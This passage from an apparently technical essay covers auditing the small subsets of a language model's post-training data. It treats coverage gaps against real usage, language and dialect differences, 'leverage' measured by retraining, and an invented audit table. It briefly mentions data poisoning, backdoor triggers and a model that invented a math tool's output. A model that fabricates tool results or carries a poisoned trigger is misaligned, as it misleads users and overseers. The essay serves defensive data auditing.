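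A developer with access to the training data can count the examples that share the prompt's features and look at their answers. Few examples would suggest a gap, while many with the same misplaced behavior would suggest a correlation, as with the LaTeX problems that led Tülu 3 to invent the output of a math tool. Outsiders can only change the prompt and look for clues in the model's answers, as in the test that changed Claude's name. Often a gap and a correlation both contribute, as they probably did in Tülu 3's invention denials, where adding true claims filled the gap and weakened the correlation.

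### Comparing the mix with what people ask

A gap matters more if people often ask about the subject. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of restrictions on web data, compared popular sources of pretraining text with 1,000 conversations from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from the most common web domains in one corpus, but fewer than 1% of the requests were about news. Users asked for creative writing, which is rare in the web data, in more than 30% of conversations.

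There seems to be no equally direct study of a full post-training mix, but some published figures can be compared. *How2Everything* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that 10.6% of ChatGPT conversations ask the model to edit or critique a text. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) reports that editing makes up 1.6% of Tülu 3's preference pairs, and between 1.2% and 2.8% in all four general preference datasets it examined. Editing is therefore over six times as common in ChatGPT conversations as in Tülu 3's preference data, although the two studies may define editing differently.

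A ratio like this doesn't by itself show that a domain has low coverage. Even 1.6% of Tülu 3's preference data is about 4,000 pairs, which may be plenty. Questions about drug doses for a rare disease might make up the same share of the data as of use, but with only three examples.

Records of use can also be misleading. *How2Everything* found that data analysis made up 0.4% of ChatGPT conversations but 1.9% and 5.2% of those in two public logs. The people in these logs used free research sites, which may attract different users. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), practical guidance accounts for 14.7% of the Australian conversations in WildChat, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global figures. Some of that difference may be due to how Australians use ChatGPT, but some probably comes from the log.

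A subject that looks minor in global averages can be a main use in one country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compared India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that Brazil had the largest share of health questions and Pakistan the largest share of translation. People may also stop asking for things that a model does badly, which would make a serious gap look unimportant.

### Languages and dialects

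Language gaps are easier to measure than most, because a tester can ask the same question in two languages. Djuhera and colleagues found that 95% of Tülu 3's demonstrations are in English, which leaves about 47,000 for all other languages combined. Murray and colleagues translated short English questions into Malay and compared the lengths of the answers. When asked in English how many planets there are, the model lists all eight and explains what happened to Pluto, but in Malay it only says that there are eight.

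Differences can also appear between varieties of one language. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of replies with the same content, only one of which matched the user's variety of English. They measured which reply post-training favored, adjusting for how likely each had been beforehand. In all ten families of open models, preference training favored matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The models could still produce features of African American English when asked, so they hadn't simply failed to learn them.

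Kou and colleagues then wrote preference pairs that rewarded matching the user's dialect but kept standard English for users who write it. A model trained on these pairs matched dialect features that weren't in the training data, with no detectable increase in dialect for users of standard English. Here too, examples of both when to use a behavior and when not to use it seem to have kept the behavior from spreading to the wrong situations.

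These studies measure the length and style of answers, which are weak evidence of safety, but the same design would also work for testing it. A tester would translate harmful requests, along with harmless ones that sound similar, and compare refusal rates across languages. The harmless requests are needed because a model that refuses everything in Malay would otherwise look safe. Fluent speakers would have to check the translations and answers, because a model that misunderstands a dangerous request can look as if it has complied or refused.

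### Retraining without one small set

None of these methods shows how much a particular small set controls. The direct test is the one for dominance, which compares retraining without the set to retraining without as many random examples. We can express the result as the set's leverage:

leverage = |b(without the set) − b(without random examples)|,

where b is how often the model shows the behavior on requests in the set's domain, averaged over several training runs. If the model names its maker correctly 5% of the time without the identity prompts and 95% of the time without 220 random examples, their leverage is 90 percentage points.

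Suppose that b varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the developer does five runs of each kind. The standard error of the difference is

2 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 1.3 points,

so a leverage of 10 points would be unmistakable and one of 2 points would not. That takes ten training runs for one set, which is too expensive to do for every cluster in the data.

Developers can reduce the compute this takes. Murray and colleagues used the smallest Tülu 3 model as a stand-in for the larger ones, which had learned similar associations. A developer could also remove several unrelated small sets in the same run and test each domain separately, although the results would be hard to interpret if the sets interact, as the invention denials did with the rest of CoCoNot. Developers already train some models that could be used for these tests. Lambert and colleagues repeatedly added and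 removed whole datasets while building Tülu 3's mix, and could also have tested those models on each dataset's subject.

A variation is to keep the prompts and reverse the answers, for instance by crediting a different company with making the model. Removing a set measures what it contributes now. Reversing its answers is more useful for judging the danger from mistakes or poisoning, because it measures how far a set of that size could push the model the other way. Reversal will often have the larger effect, since swapping the answers in OLMo 2's preference pairs changed the model more than deleting the pairs did. Murray and colleagues removed and balanced the invention examples but didn't reverse them.

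### An invented audit

Here is how a developer might combine these measurements. The mix has a million demonstrations, and all the numbers are invented. Severity is a judgment of how bad one wrong answer would be, from 1 to 100. Leverage is the fraction of answers in the domain that change when the developer removes the relevant small set (for email, the largest editing dataset). Since there is nothing to remove for the new tool, the developer adds 100 trial examples instead. The score is

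score = requests per 100,000 × severity × leverage.

| Domain | Relevant examples | Requests per 100,000 | Severity | Leverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canceling orders with a new tool | 0 | 200 | 10 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Health questions in Malay | 150 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 900 |
| The model's own identity | 250 | 500 | 1 | 0.80 | 400 |
| Drug doses for rare diseases | 60 | 5 | 100 | 0.40 | 200 |
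| Editing email | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The new tool comes first, and the developer should write examples for it, since a hundred of them already changed half of the answers. For health questions in Malay, the developer should read the 150 existing examples before adding more, because they have a lot of influence and any mistakes in them could reach users. Email comes last, even though it accounts for a tenth of all requests, because no single dataset strongly affects the answers.

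If reading time is the main constraint, dividing the score by the number of examples makes sense. Health questions in Malay then get 6 points per example, drug doses 3.3 and identity 1.6, so drug doses move ahead of identity. Sixty examples take an hour or two to read, though the reader would need to be a pharmacist.

The ranking is approximate because the gap between the top two scores is smaller than the likely error in measuring leverage. It would also change if the developer considered a wrong dose 100 times as bad as a botched cancellation instead of ten times, since drug doses would then score 2,000 and come first.

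The score can miss a serious gap when the examples in that domain have no effect on the model. Suppose the 60 examples of drug doses were too few to teach the model anything, and it gave dangerous doses 30% of the time with or without them. Their leverage would be zero, making the score zero too, even though this would be one of the worst gaps in the mix. The developer therefore also has to measure how often the model fails in each domain. Replacing leverage with the failure rate would give drug doses a score of 5 × 100 × 0.30 = 150.

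The table would miss other gaps. A list of subjects wouldn't include a feature such as LaTeX, which cuts across a well-covered subject, and tests within each domain wouldn't show that answers about economics had changed the model's views on medicine. The score depends on how often people make a request today, so it gives no weight to a tool that comes out next month or to a backdoor trigger that only the attacker knows.
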